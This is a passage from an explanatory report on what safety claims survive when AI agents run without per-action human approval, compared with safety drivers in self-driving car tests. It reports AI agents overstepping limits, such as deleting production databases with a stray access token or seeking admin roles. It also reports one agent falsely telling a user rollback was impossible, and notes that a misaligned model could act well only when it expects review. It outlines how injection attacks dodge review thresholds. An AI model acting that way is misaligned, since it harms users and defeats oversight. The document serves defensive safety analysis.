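Sampled review can't keep an agent within its task, but it can show how often the agent strays. Zhang and colleagues ran 720 combinations of agent and task three times each, and 24.3% of the combinations had at least one violation. If each run had carried an independent 19.2% chance of a violation, about 47% would have. The violations were concentrated in particular combinations, so reviewing the first few runs of a recurring job should reveal a good deal about later ones. This may not hold if the job changes, as Yue's did when she moved from the test inbox to the real one.

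### Injected instructions and the user's confirmation

If an argument explicitly relies on the user confirming each action to keep planted instructions from doing harm, it fails as soon as she stops confirming. The agent may still be safe from injection for other reasons, but showing that would take a different argument and different evidence. For example, in tests that Anthropic commissioned, no attack succeeded against Claude models running with an automated reviewer.

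Reviewing a sample works worse here than for honest errors, because an attacker can adapt to it. If the plumbing firm's owner reviews only payments above $1,000, a fraudster who guesses the threshold can ask for $6,500 in seven invoices of about $930 each. Random checks are harder to avoid, but checking one payment in ten would still miss most one-off frauds.

A firm can instead design the agent so that an injection has little to work with. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) identifies three properties that make injection dangerous in combination:

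- The agent processes text from untrusted sources.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these three properties within one session. An agent that needs all three shouldn't run on its own and requires human approval or some other reliable check.

Meta applies this to an email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to forward the user's private mail to an attacker. The developer could let the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, keep it away from private data, or let it send new messages only to trusted recipients. Each of these can work without a person reviewing the assistant's actions. Meta's remaining option is to have a person check each draft. That option relies on the human-review premise, and Meta warns that users may approve drafts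 without checking them.

The plumbing firm's agent has all three properties, since it reads emails from strangers, has access to the bank account and makes payments. The owner can't sensibly remove any of them completely, but she could restrict payments to accounts on a list she maintains herself. The fraudster's account wouldn't be on it, so the $6,500 payment would fail even if the agent believed the email. She would then review perhaps a dozen new suppliers a year instead of 4,800 payments, and she could phone each supplier.

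This works only if the agent can't edit the list. It also wouldn't stop the $1,800 duplicate, which went to a genuine supplier. Meta similarly says that its own rule isn't sufficient protection against an agent's mistakes.

### Finding mistakes early

When pre-execution review stops, "early" depends on who notices the consequences and how soon.

In another example based on Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared computing cluster. The agent searched the cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic points out that the job could have belonged to somebody else. In that case, the user might assume the agent had cancelled the right job, and its owner might learn of the mistake only when the expected results failed to arrive.

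Some mistakes are obvious without any review. A company whose live database disappears will usually find out quickly because its product stops working. A duplicate payment to a regular supplier disrupts nothing and could go unnoticed until somebody reconciles the accounts. A claim that people find mistakes early may hold for the first kind of failure but not the second, so a safety case should specify which kind the claim covers.

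Sampling can find a recurring error but helps little with a mistake that happens once. At the plumbing firm, checking every tenth payment would take about five months on average to find a recurring error.

The agent's own report can't replace the reviewer either. After Lemkin discovered the Replit deletion, the agent told him that he couldn't roll the database back. He restored the data anyway, and The Stack found that Replit's introductory documentation described the rollback feature. SaaStr attributes the false statement partly to the agent's lack of access to that documentation.

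The UT Austin slides recommend that the software keep a receipt for every consequential action, recording what the agent intended, who approved it and what changed, and that somebody check the receipts against the outside world. For the plumbing firm, that could mean comparing the bank statement with its purchase orders every week. A program could make the comparison and show the owner only the payments that don't match. She would still find the duplicate only after the money had gone, but within days.

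### Who answers for an action

Companies can also argue that the user authorised whatever the agent did and so is responsible for it. This is a claim about who should take the blame or pay for the harm, and it doesn't make harm less likely. It belongs in a safety argument only if holding users responsible is likely to make them more careful, and the approval studies give little reason to assume that.

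Review is the factual basis for claiming that the owner authorised a payment. If she saw a payment of $1,800 to a named supplier and approved it, she authorised that payment. If nobody reviews payments, she authorised the agent only to pay the firm's bills, and somebody has to decide whether paying a bill twice falls within that instruction. If she reviews a sample, she authorised the payments she approved and perhaps accepted a risk with the others.

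People disagree about what an instruction covers even when they know what the agent did. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a performer asks an AI agent to send performance dates to a booking agent. The AI agent also sends the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. A human judge considered the extra details unauthorised, while the AI model that scored the runs treated them as useful context.

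Software that checks for consent has similar trouble. Anthropic found that when its automated reviewer wrongly allowed a dangerous action, it had usually detected the danger but mistaken something the user had said for permission. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history, and approving one action doesn't authorise a similar one later.

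Even without the check, the owner may well be responsible for the agent's actions. Zhang and colleagues note that users may be held responsible for what their agents do, particularly at work. But a firm that relies on this should say that she is responsible because she deployed the agent, and shouldn't imply that she approved each payment.

The original claim holds again only if each approval refers to one exact action. In the UT Austin design, the agent prepares the action in full, including its targets, values and timing. The person approves that version, and the approval can be used once, within 15 minutes. Immediately before running the action, the software checks that nothing relevant has changed. If something has, it stops and prepares a new request.

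A firm that can't get an approval for every action could instead ask the user to authorise actions within set limits, such as any payment under $500 to a listed supplier. She would then have knowingly accepted those actions. According to the slides, software should also never treat an operator's unavailability as permission.

### One missing check, four causes

Anthropic writes that blocking the action is the defence against all four causes of dangerous behaviour it lists. This is reasonable if the check works, since a blocked payment does no harm, no matter why the agent attempted it. Without the check, the cause matters more, because the firm needs a different replacement for each one.

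Overeagerness may be the hardest problem to catch without human review, so the claim that the agent stays within its task is weakened most. When the agent pays the disputed bill because the supplier sounded upset, the supplier is on the owner's list, the account number is right and the amount matches the invoice. The owner would have refused only because she knew about the dispute, and unless she has recorded it somewhere, no other safeguard has that information. Similarly, in the branch deletion, the missing fact was the user's intention.

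User review may help less with honest mistakes than with overeager actions. A person who sees a request to cancel a job with a long identification number may not know whose job it is, while a program can look up the owner. At the plumbing firm, software could compare each payee with the purchase order, probably more reliably than someone reading her fortieth invoice of the day. If the firm removes human review, it then loses mainly early detection, which other checks can partly provide.

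Injection is the one cause against which a firm may be better protected without prompts, if it replaces them with a restriction such as the payee list. Evidence about injection doesn't carry over to the other causes, because an agent that resisted every attack could still overstep often. Zhang and colleagues tested agents on 87 matched pairs of tasks. The agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs containing malicious instructions and 23.5% of runs containing only ordinary pressures, such as a vague request.

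Misalignment would undermine sampling in particular. A model pursuing its own goal would have reason to behave well when it expected review, so its reviewed actions would be poor evidence about the rest. Confirmation requests would add almost nothing, because the agent decides whether to make them. Only limits the model can't change and checks it can't predict would remain. A firm that drops review also has fewer chances to notice a misaligned model.

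### Claims that survive

Replit's response to the 2025 deletion supports a safety claim that doesn't depend on anyone reading the agent's commands. In Lemkin's project, the agent had been working on the live database. Replit now gives each published app a separate production database and states in its documentation that the agent can't modify it. That restriction would probably have prevented the deletion even if the agent had ignored every instruction.

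The claim does not cover changes to the database's structure. The agent can still make these changes in the development database, for example by removing a column, and publishing the app applies them to the production database. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a copy and waits for the user's approval. If the user doesn't confirm that a column has only been renamed, publishing deletes the data in it. For structural changes, the safety of the live data still depends on pre-execution review.

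The restriction also covers only the database that Replit manages. The documentation tells users to check whether their app uses another database through a separate connection. An agent with access to that connection might be able to change live data there.

An incident in April 2026 shows that a permission can be wider than anybody intended. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a programming agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Railway, which hosted the database, gave its account in Abdelwahab's blog post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated, found an access token stored on the user's computer, and used it to order the deletion. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway offered narrower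 ones, but its setup process didn't make clear which to choose.

Before anyone claims in a safety case that an agent can't reach production data, they have to look for every credential the agent could find, including those nobody meant to give it. An agent that sets up access for others could also grant more than was requested. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude, when asked to provide read-only access to billing, had tried to grant a role with full administrative control, but the automated reviewer blocked it.

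Isolation can also fail. In several 2026 test incidents, agents reached real systems from environments their developers believed were closed.

Spending limits still work without a reviewer, because the bank or payment service rejects any payment above the limit. At the plumbing firm, a limit of $2,000 per payment would stop the $6,500 fraud but allow the $1,800 duplicate. It also wouldn't limit the total, so at 400 payments a month the agent could in principle send $800,000.

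A monthly limit would cap the total, but if the firm normally pays suppliers $300,000 a month, the limit must be at least that high, so the worst case is still losing a month's payments. Spending limits work much better for an agent that occasionally buys office supplies than for one whose main job is paying bills.

Backups support the claim that the firm can recover deleted data, as long as the agent can't delete them too. Railway warns in its documentation that wiping a volume, the storage that holds a database, deletes all of its backups, and recommends keeping a separate copy of the data. In the PocketOS case, Computing reported that a single command from the agent destroyed both the database and its backups. Abdelwahab says that the backups only appeared to be lost, and that Railway also keeps copies elsewhere for disasters. Railway recovered the data, but PocketOS had a 30-hour outage.

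PocketOS also discovered that an undo feature may not cover the interface an agent uses. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used the programming interface, where deletions took effect at once. Abdelwahab explains that a person typing a command knows why they are doing it, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

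The delay still relies on a person, who has to notice the deletion within 48 hours but doesn't have to inspect it beforehand. If an agent deletes a little-used archive at six on a Friday evening, the firm has until six on Sunday evening to undo it, but the staff may not look at that archive until the end of the quarter. A firm could have the software notify a named person of every scheduled deletion, and count the undo feature as a safeguard only if that person is on duty at weekends.

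Undoing an agent's actions doesn't help when the harm is disclosure. *SNARE* describes four agents that exposed the passwords to live systems during a routine database migration. The owner can change the passwords, but restoring a backup won't remove any copies already made.

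## What did safety drivers contribute to the safety of test cars?

Companies that test automated cars on public roads have relied on a human check for years, and have usually said so. While the software drives, a safety driver sits behind the wheel, watches the road and takes over when the software fails. Having a person monitor an automatic system and step in when necessary is called supervisory control.

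Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, describes the job in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). Its test drivers leave steering and route planning to the system, watch what it does, and stay ready to take control if a collision threatens. Waymo says that only a tiny fraction of takeovers are related to safety, but that those few make a collision less likely than if the car had been on its own.

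The argument for testing this way is short:

1. The software is immature and will sometimes fail dangerously.
2. A trained driver will notice each dangerous failure and take over in time.
3. So the car is safe enough to test among other road users.

The second line serves as a human-review premise, although the driver responds to what the car is already doing instead of approving it in advance. If she looks away for five seconds, she reviews nothing the car does in that time, even though her presence for the whole trip makes coverage seem complete.

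Arizona asked for little evidence that the second line was true. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the state's rules in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). From March 1, 2018, a company testing a car with nobody inside had to state in writing, among other things, that the car could bring itself to a reasonably safe state if its software failed. A company with a person in the car didn't have to submit anything. California required a permit, special training and a driver who was either in control or actively monitoring. By late January 2019, California had approved 62 permits for testing with a driver and one for testing without.

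### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's automated driving system, which had been in control for about 19 minutes. One safety driver was on board. NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's sensors and cameras:

| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
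|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up at about 1 second |
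| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the driver takes over | Starts to steer left, at 39 mph |

Each time the software changed the pedestrian's classification, it discarded her previous locations, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. Uber also hadn't designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber introduced the one-second delay, which it called action suppression, because false alarms could make the car brake violently. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the driver could take over. Afterwards, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. In Tempe, hard braking could no longer prevent the crash, so the software didn't brake hard even to reduce the force of the impact.

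The main safeguard in such an emergency was therefore the driver. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But this driver had a television show streaming on her phone, and she had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down toward it. On an earlier pass along the same road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, long enough for a car to travel a third of a mile at the 45 mph speed limit.

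An alert at the start of the delay might not have saved the pedestrian, since it would have come only 1.2 seconds before impact. Earlier in the trip, the driver took control three seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging. One response to a routine warning doesn't establish how fast she would react in an emergency, but it suggests that 1.2 seconds would have given her little time to act.

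### Fewer safeguards, more reliance on the driver

The Volvo came with its own system for detecting pedestrians and braking automatically. Uber turned it off whenever the test software was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system switched on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but a British research group also found, in a track test with a dummy, that the system would avoid the collision or greatly reduce the car's speed.

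Uber had also cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Until autumn 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat and logged unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave the safety driver a tablet that simplified the logging, and merged the two jobs. The company said this let it put more test cars on the road. Logging was the second employee's official task, but NTSB points out that this person had also been another pair of eyes and a reminder to the driver of her responsibilities. The driver now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet.

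So Uber relied more heavily on the driver but did little to check that she was watching the road. Its cars had cameras facing the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Through these checks, Uber identified 18 drivers who had broken its ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Because the checks were rare, the true number could have been much higher. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the driver in the Tempe crash. A few months before the crash, she had received a performance award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

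The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and failure to address automation complacency as contributing factors. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less carefully than it requires, typically because it seldom fails. The driver had completed this route 73 times with the software in control. The NTSB also found that the pedestrian's actions and Arizona's weak oversight had contributed.

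The argument for testing fails whether or not watching television at the wheel counts as misconduct (NTSB does describe the driver's distraction as deliberate). If the argument assumes that drivers watch the road, it needs evidence that they do, and Uber had the cameras to collect it.

Safety drivers had probably prevented some earlier crashes. Uber's cars had covered this route about 50,000 times, and drivers told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Yet Uber's records for the previous 18 months list 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode, none of which involved a test car hitting a pedestrian. Part of the reason may be that drivers took control in time. The software could also predict some of these crossings if it consistently recognised the person as a pedestrian, so the records can't show how much the drivers contributed.

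When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and limited the speed to 25 mph. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also kept Volvo's braking system on and removed the one-second delay, so less depended on the driver.

### Judging the driver and the car together

In April 2019, about a year after the crash, Koopman and Osyk set out in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* what a company should have to show before it relies on a safety driver. It should have to show that the driver is alert and able to respond in time, that she will handle the failure adequately once she responds, and that the software fails in ways a person can realistically supervise.

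They treat the driver and the car as one system. Its failures include those that the software causes and the driver doesn't correct:

rate of uncorrected failures = rate of software failures × share that the driver fails to correct

As the software improves, failures become rarer and the driver becomes worse at catching them. Suppose the software fails dangerously once every 100 miles and the driver misses one failure in 1,000. The car then has an uncorrected failure every 100,000 miles. If the software improves to one failure every 1,000 miles, but the driver now misses one in 50, the car has an uncorrected failure every 50,000 miles, which makes the test twice as dangerous as before.

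These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is plausible. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* gives the example of ordinary cruise control, which drivers have to adjust every few miles. This keeps them alert, and they rarely fail to brake when traffic slows. Better software removes those reminders to pay attention. Eventually it may fail so seldom that even an inattentive driver is good enough, but a test programme first has to get through a dangerous period in between, when a company might be tempted to relax supervision because the car is driving so well.

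Each part of Koopman and Osyk's case needs its own evidence. Training records can't establish alertness, which varies from minute to minute. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) proposes combining sensor data from the driver and the vehicle into a measure of attention that could trigger warnings. Reaction time depends partly on whether the car alerts the driver. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a takeover as starting with a request from the car and usually lasting a few seconds. In Tempe, the alert came far too late to start a takeover.

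The driver must also be able to override the software, because paying attention doesn't help if the car doesn't respond to the brake pedal. The blog post *SAE J3018 for operational safety* (2024) recommends that a test car's emergency stop button and takeover controls meet ISO 26262, an established safety standard for vehicle electronics, even if the experimental software doesn't.

The same questions apply to cars that people buy. Koopman says in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that when a system controls both speed and steering under a driver's supervision, safety depends on the driver being able to intervene effectively, which is "easier said than done". The NTSB had already found that drivers relied too much on such systems in crashes in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018.

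### What SAE J3018 asks for

The main industry standard for safety drivers is J3018. SAE International, an engineering standards body, first issued it in 2015, so guidance on training and overseeing drivers existed before the Tempe crash. SAE published the current version in December 2020 to incorporate a 2019 best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group. This version covers training safety drivers and running road tests.

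AVSC asks companies to choose drivers who expect the software to fail. Drivers should practise on a closed course while trainers introduce faults, and later return for refresher training, because they rarely use these skills on the road. AVSC recommends at least two people in the car during early testing, and suggests a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving. It bans personal phones. It also asks companies to monitor the driver's attention, with live warnings or periodic reviews of the recordings. AVSC adds that monitoring may matter more as the software matures and the driver's attention becomes more likely to wander.

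In 2018, Uber's safety drivers trained for at least three weeks, practised with motorised dummies that imitated pedestrians, and knew that they could lose their jobs for using a phone. But Uber did not regularly check whether they followed their training in the car.

The SAE J3018 standard covers driver monitoring, but SAE International states that the guidelines don't address collecting and keeping data on drivers' performance. *SAE J3018 for operational safety* recommends that every company follow the standard, but criticises it for seeming to assume that training will make testing safe enough. A company could probably comply with the standard without knowing what share of dangerous failures its drivers catch.

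### How driving differs from approving an agent's actions

Takeover counts are as hard to interpret as counts of refused approval prompts. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) examined 5,781 takeovers at speeds above about 7 mph. It screened them for possible safety problems, such as unusually sharp movements, and manually reviewed 749 cases. In 43.1% of those, the car was closing rapidly on the vehicle ahead, and in 13.0%, that vehicle was apparently missing from the system's log, registered late or misrepresented. Many of the other takeovers may have been for comfort or convenience, like many of Claude Code users' plan rejections.

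Takeover counts can also create a bad incentive. California requires companies to report how often drivers or the software end automated driving. The NTSB notes criticism that a developer could report fewer of these events by letting the software keep driving in riskier situations. Similarly, an agent developer could report fewer interruptions by having the agent ask humans less often.

A safety driver has much less time to decide than a user approving an agent's action. The car keeps moving while the driver decides, so a failure continues if she does nothing. An approval prompt holds the action until the user answers, so doing nothing is safe. This should make approval easier, and a user who misses a dangerous command has usually had as long as she wanted to read it. But the agent can't continue until she answers, and she has to choose "allow" to get the work done.

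A user who watches an agent run without prompts is much closer to a safety driver, but often has worse controls. A safety driver can press the brake pedal, whereas Summer Yue couldn't use her phone to stop her agent.

Safety drivers can see the road for themselves. When police returned to the site in Tempe at night, an officer driving slowly in the same car could see a colleague standing in for the pedestrian from 637 feet before the point of impact. The safety driver could have seen the pedestrian through the windscreen without knowing how the software had classified her. Someone approving an agent's command often has no such independent view, and may have only the text of the command and the agent's explanation.

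The driver can't see whether the software is about to respond. A car that has failed to recognise a pedestrian may look, for a while, just like one that will brake in a moment. Uber expected its drivers to step in only when a collision was imminent. A driver in Tempe who waited one second to see whether the car would slow down would have used between a quarter and half of the time she had.

However, she could have acted before she was sure. A driver can brake lightly, see what happens and hand control back a few seconds later, so an unnecessary takeover does little harm. An approver judges separate requests, usually by allowing or refusing each one, and may not see their combined effect, as in Hossain and colleagues' example of the file built from private invoices. Refusing a request stops that action, but the agent still decides what to try next.

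## What had to be shown before the safety driver was removed?

A company that wants to remove the safety driver from its cars usually has a long record of driving with one. Like Uber's record, it leaves out the crashes that the safety drivers prevented, so a low crash rate can come from good software, good drivers or both.

Counting takeovers doesn't solve the problem, because drivers choose when to take over. In the same car on the same route, a nervous driver might take control 40 times in 1,000 miles and a relaxed one five. The nervous driver makes the software look worse, and may also prevent more crashes.

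A company can do better by estimating what would have happened without each takeover, as Waymo did with simulations for its 2020 safety data. Waymo counted 18 actual collisions and minor contacts, plus 29 that happened only in simulation, so a count of real events alone would have left out more than half. These simulations depend on guesses about how the car and everyone around it would have moved, but they include crashes that the test drivers prevented.

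### Tesla's figures for supervised driving

Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which drives while the owner watches the road. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles driven with FSD in the United States and Canada, or one every 5.3 million miles. According to Electrek, Tesla compares this with one every 660,000 miles for the average US driver, which makes the rate with FSD about an eighth as high.

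Tesla says it filtered the data as little as possible. It acknowledges that differences between its own records and government statistics could raise or lower the US average, but maintains that the improvement is large enough to hold despite them. Tesla is also careful to limit its claim to supervised driving. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) quotes it as saying that a collision becomes less likely when FSD is "engaged and under your active supervision". That is the right claim to test for an owner who intends to keep watching the road.

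In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman calls the report "marketing puffery" and argues that the fine print undermines its headline claims. For example, he says the US average reflects cars more than 12 years old, which makes it a poor match for recent Teslas. EVwire reports that Tesla's later figures show reductions in major collisions ranging from 40.3% on local streets to 68.8% on arterial roads, compared with the 88% implied by the headline comparison.

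A fairer comparison group would still not reveal how FSD drives alone. Suppose that drivers cause none of the collisions themselves and prevent some share of those the software would otherwise have had:

| Share of major collisions the driver prevents | Miles per major collision without the driver |
|---|---|
| None | 5.3 million |
| 50% | 2.65 million |
| 87.5% | About 660,000, the same as the US average |
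| 99% | 53,000 |

Tesla's collision figures are compatible with every row, so FSD on its own could be much safer than the average driver or more than ten times as dangerous.

Tesla's evidence for European regulators has the same gap. Its *Article 39* dashboard lists more than 793,000 miles of supervised testing in eight countries with no collision due to FSD's performance. A driver with the average US collision rate would have about a 30% chance of driving that far without a major collision, and the people supervising the test cars may have prevented some collisions.

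In January 2026, Elon Musk said Tesla needed about 10 billion miles of driving data to achieve safe unsupervised driving, according to Electrek. Those miles can help engineers find and fix failures. But however many supervised miles Tesla collects, it can't determine the unsupervised crash rate without also estimating how many crashes its drivers prevented.

### California's separate permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a driver and another for testing without one. Under rules announced in the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must complete 50,000 miles of each kind of testing, or 500,000 miles of each for heavy trucks, before it can apply for commercial deployment.

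Mileage alone is weak evidence. At the US average rate in Tesla's comparison, a driver has about a 93% chance of covering 50,000 miles without a major collision, so a clean record would hardly distinguish an excellent system from a mediocre one. The DMV's other requirements probably matter more. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a company applying for a driverless permit to report every relevant system failure from the past year of supervised testing and its cause, along with crashes and certain braking events. The company must also describe its safety case, including how the car contacts remote staff for help and how long the connection takes.

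A driverless permit covers only the conditions for which the company applied. Seven kinds of change require a new application and another 25,000 miles with a driver. These include operating in a new area, at different hours, on a new type of road or with a different vehicle model, and raising the top speed by more than 15 mph. If problems emerge, the DMV can require the company to put a driver back in the car.

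The same reform ended California's requirement to report every "disengagement", including takeovers for routine or precautionary reasons. The California DMV wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that these reports gave no "meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report takeovers in response to a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably, even if a simulation predicts that no crash would have followed.

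The new count is cleaner, but it could miss some of the takeovers that matter most. In the Tempe crash, the software kept running while it misjudged the pedestrian. If the driver had braked in time, a company might have classed her takeover as precautionary and left it out of the count.

UL 4600, an engineering standard first issued in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It calls for a safety case but doesn't set a number of test miles. When the vehicle, its software or its conditions of use change, the company has to identify and update the affected parts of the case. The company also has to monitor whether the case's assumptions hold on the road. Removing the driver affects nearly all the evidence from supervised testing, so a company following this approach couldn't just reuse the crash rate from those tests. California doesn't prescribe UL 4600 or any other single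 standard, but asks companies to explain which standards they used.

### Waymo's record without drivers

Waymo described its approach in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023). Its main claim is that its system poses no unreasonable risk, which it supports with evidence about the design of the hardware and software, how the car drives, and how the company runs the service. Waymo predicts the system's performance before a launch and then checks the prediction against what happens on the road.

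The later check uses what Waymo calls rider-only miles, driven with nobody at the wheel. No safety driver can prevent a crash in those miles, so the record doesn't have the gap in Tesla's figures. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two peer-reviewed comparisons by Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo. The first covered 7.1 million miles. The second, published in 2025, covered 56.7 million and divided crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction it found was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where crashes with a reported injury were 96% less frequent than for human drivers.

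*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a separate comparison based on insurance claims. Waymo gave a more recent figure for serious injuries in a letter that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) released.

| Measure | Waymo's miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes | 7.1 million | 55% fewer |
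| Crashes with any reported injury | 7.1 million | 80% fewer |
| Claims for property damage | 25.3 million | 88% fewer |
| Claims for bodily injury | 25.3 million | 92% fewer |
| Crashes with serious injury or worse | 127 million | 90% fewer |

The insurance study also compared Waymo's cars with recent models with modern driver assistance, which answers the kind of objection Koopman raised about Tesla's older comparison cars. The reductions barely changed, at 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury.

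This is strong evidence about crashes in the places where Waymo has operated, though much of it comes from the company. It is weaker evidence about dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone. For example, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children. This is illegal, but it only affects the crash rate if a car hits someone. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, estimates very roughly that they did this perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. The cars also keep meeting situations they can't handle as Waymo expands to 15 US cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

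### Tesla takes the monitors out

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with employees in the cars as safety monitors. Musk announced in January 2026 that the company was removing them, but the change took months. In August, IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026) reported signs that the Austin service had gone fully unmonitored, citing the founder of a website that tracks the cars. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reached a similarly cautious conclusion.

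Tesla wrote in its March letter to Markey that it had operated "a fully autonomous rideshare service" in Austin since June 2025. That period includes the months when a monitor was on board, so a reader who took the description literally could credit the software with a record that the monitors helped produce.

Tesla announced in September that its robotaxis had driven more than one million miles without monitors, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). These are the right miles to count, but there are still few of them. A driver with the US average rate of major collisions would have about a 22% chance of covering a million miles without one, so even a perfect record would be only modest evidence that the cars are safer. Waymo had passed 200 million rider-only miles by February.

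Tesla is also testing a car with no steering wheel on Austin's roads (Curry, 2026, *Elon Musk's Driverless Cybercab Finally Hits Public Roads*). If the tests go badly, putting an ordinary safety driver back in this car would be much harder.

### The people who remained

People remained part of the system after the safety driver was removed. Driverless cars can contact remote assistants, who look at camera images and answer questions or suggest a path. California's rules distinguish these assistants from remote drivers, who steer or brake from a distance and need a permit from the DMV.

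Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for roughly every 43. That is too few to watch every car, and Waymo says they don't try to. They respond when a car sends a request, and the car can reject their advice. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says the car resolves most requests before anyone answers. The company has a tool for prompting a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but has used it only in training.

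Tesla gives its remote staff more control. As a last resort, they can take over a car that is stopped or nearly stopped and drive it at up to 10 mph.

Waymo's remote assistants do not replace a safety driver's emergency braking, which Waymo leaves entirely to the car. The NTSB found that after a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the curb. The assistant had no part in trying to avoid the collision.

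Remote staff can also introduce errors. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on January 12. A Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms. The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

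The car was right to request confirmation, and its question was clear, but the person gave the wrong answer. The car could reject bad advice but didn't do so here, perhaps because a car that is uncertain about the signals has little basis for overruling the person it has asked.

How much driverless cars depend on such answers is still unknown. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, states that all seven companies the office questioned refused to say how often remote staff intervene. Waymo argues that the number of requests is a poor measure of its system's performance because the cars resolve most of them on their own. That objection is fair, but Waymo could still publish how often an answer changed what the car did. Without that number, its crash record supports a claim only about the cars and their remote staff together, and outsiders can't tell what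 would happen if the company halved the staff.

### Testing an agent with approval off

A developer that has tested an AI agent only with approval prompts on has evidence much like Tesla's supervised miles. Before removing the prompts, it should either repeat the tests without them or count the harmful actions that reviewers prevented.

The developer can get fuller evidence by repeating the tests in a copy of the real environment, with test accounts and fake money, and letting the agent act without approval. When a reviewer rejects an action, the agent stops or tries something else, so nobody learns what it would have done next. If it had been allowed to delete the wrong table, for example, it might have noticed and restored the table, or spent an hour building on the mistake.

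If a realistic copy would be too expensive, the developer can log every refusal and work out what each refused action would have done. This is often easier than simulating a car crash, because the log contains the exact command and the developer doesn't have to guess how a pedestrian would have moved. Someone still has to separate the dangerous actions from those the user refused as a matter of taste. The count of dangerous actions is only a minimum, since reviewers approve some harmful actions without noticing.

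To be 95% confident that an agent takes fewer than one harmful action in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 test actions with no harmful ones, assuming they are independent and resemble real work. A developer could run that many in a simulated environment within days, but the plumbing firm, at 400 payments a month, would need more than six years. The firm would have to either rely on the developer's tests, provided they covered work like its own, or limit what the agent can do.

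California's list of changes also suggests when to repeat the tests. A new model, a new tool, wider permissions or a different kind of work could each make the old results unreliable. After any of these changes, the firm could turn approval prompts back on for a trial period and decide in advance which results would make it keep them.

### Where driving is a poor guide

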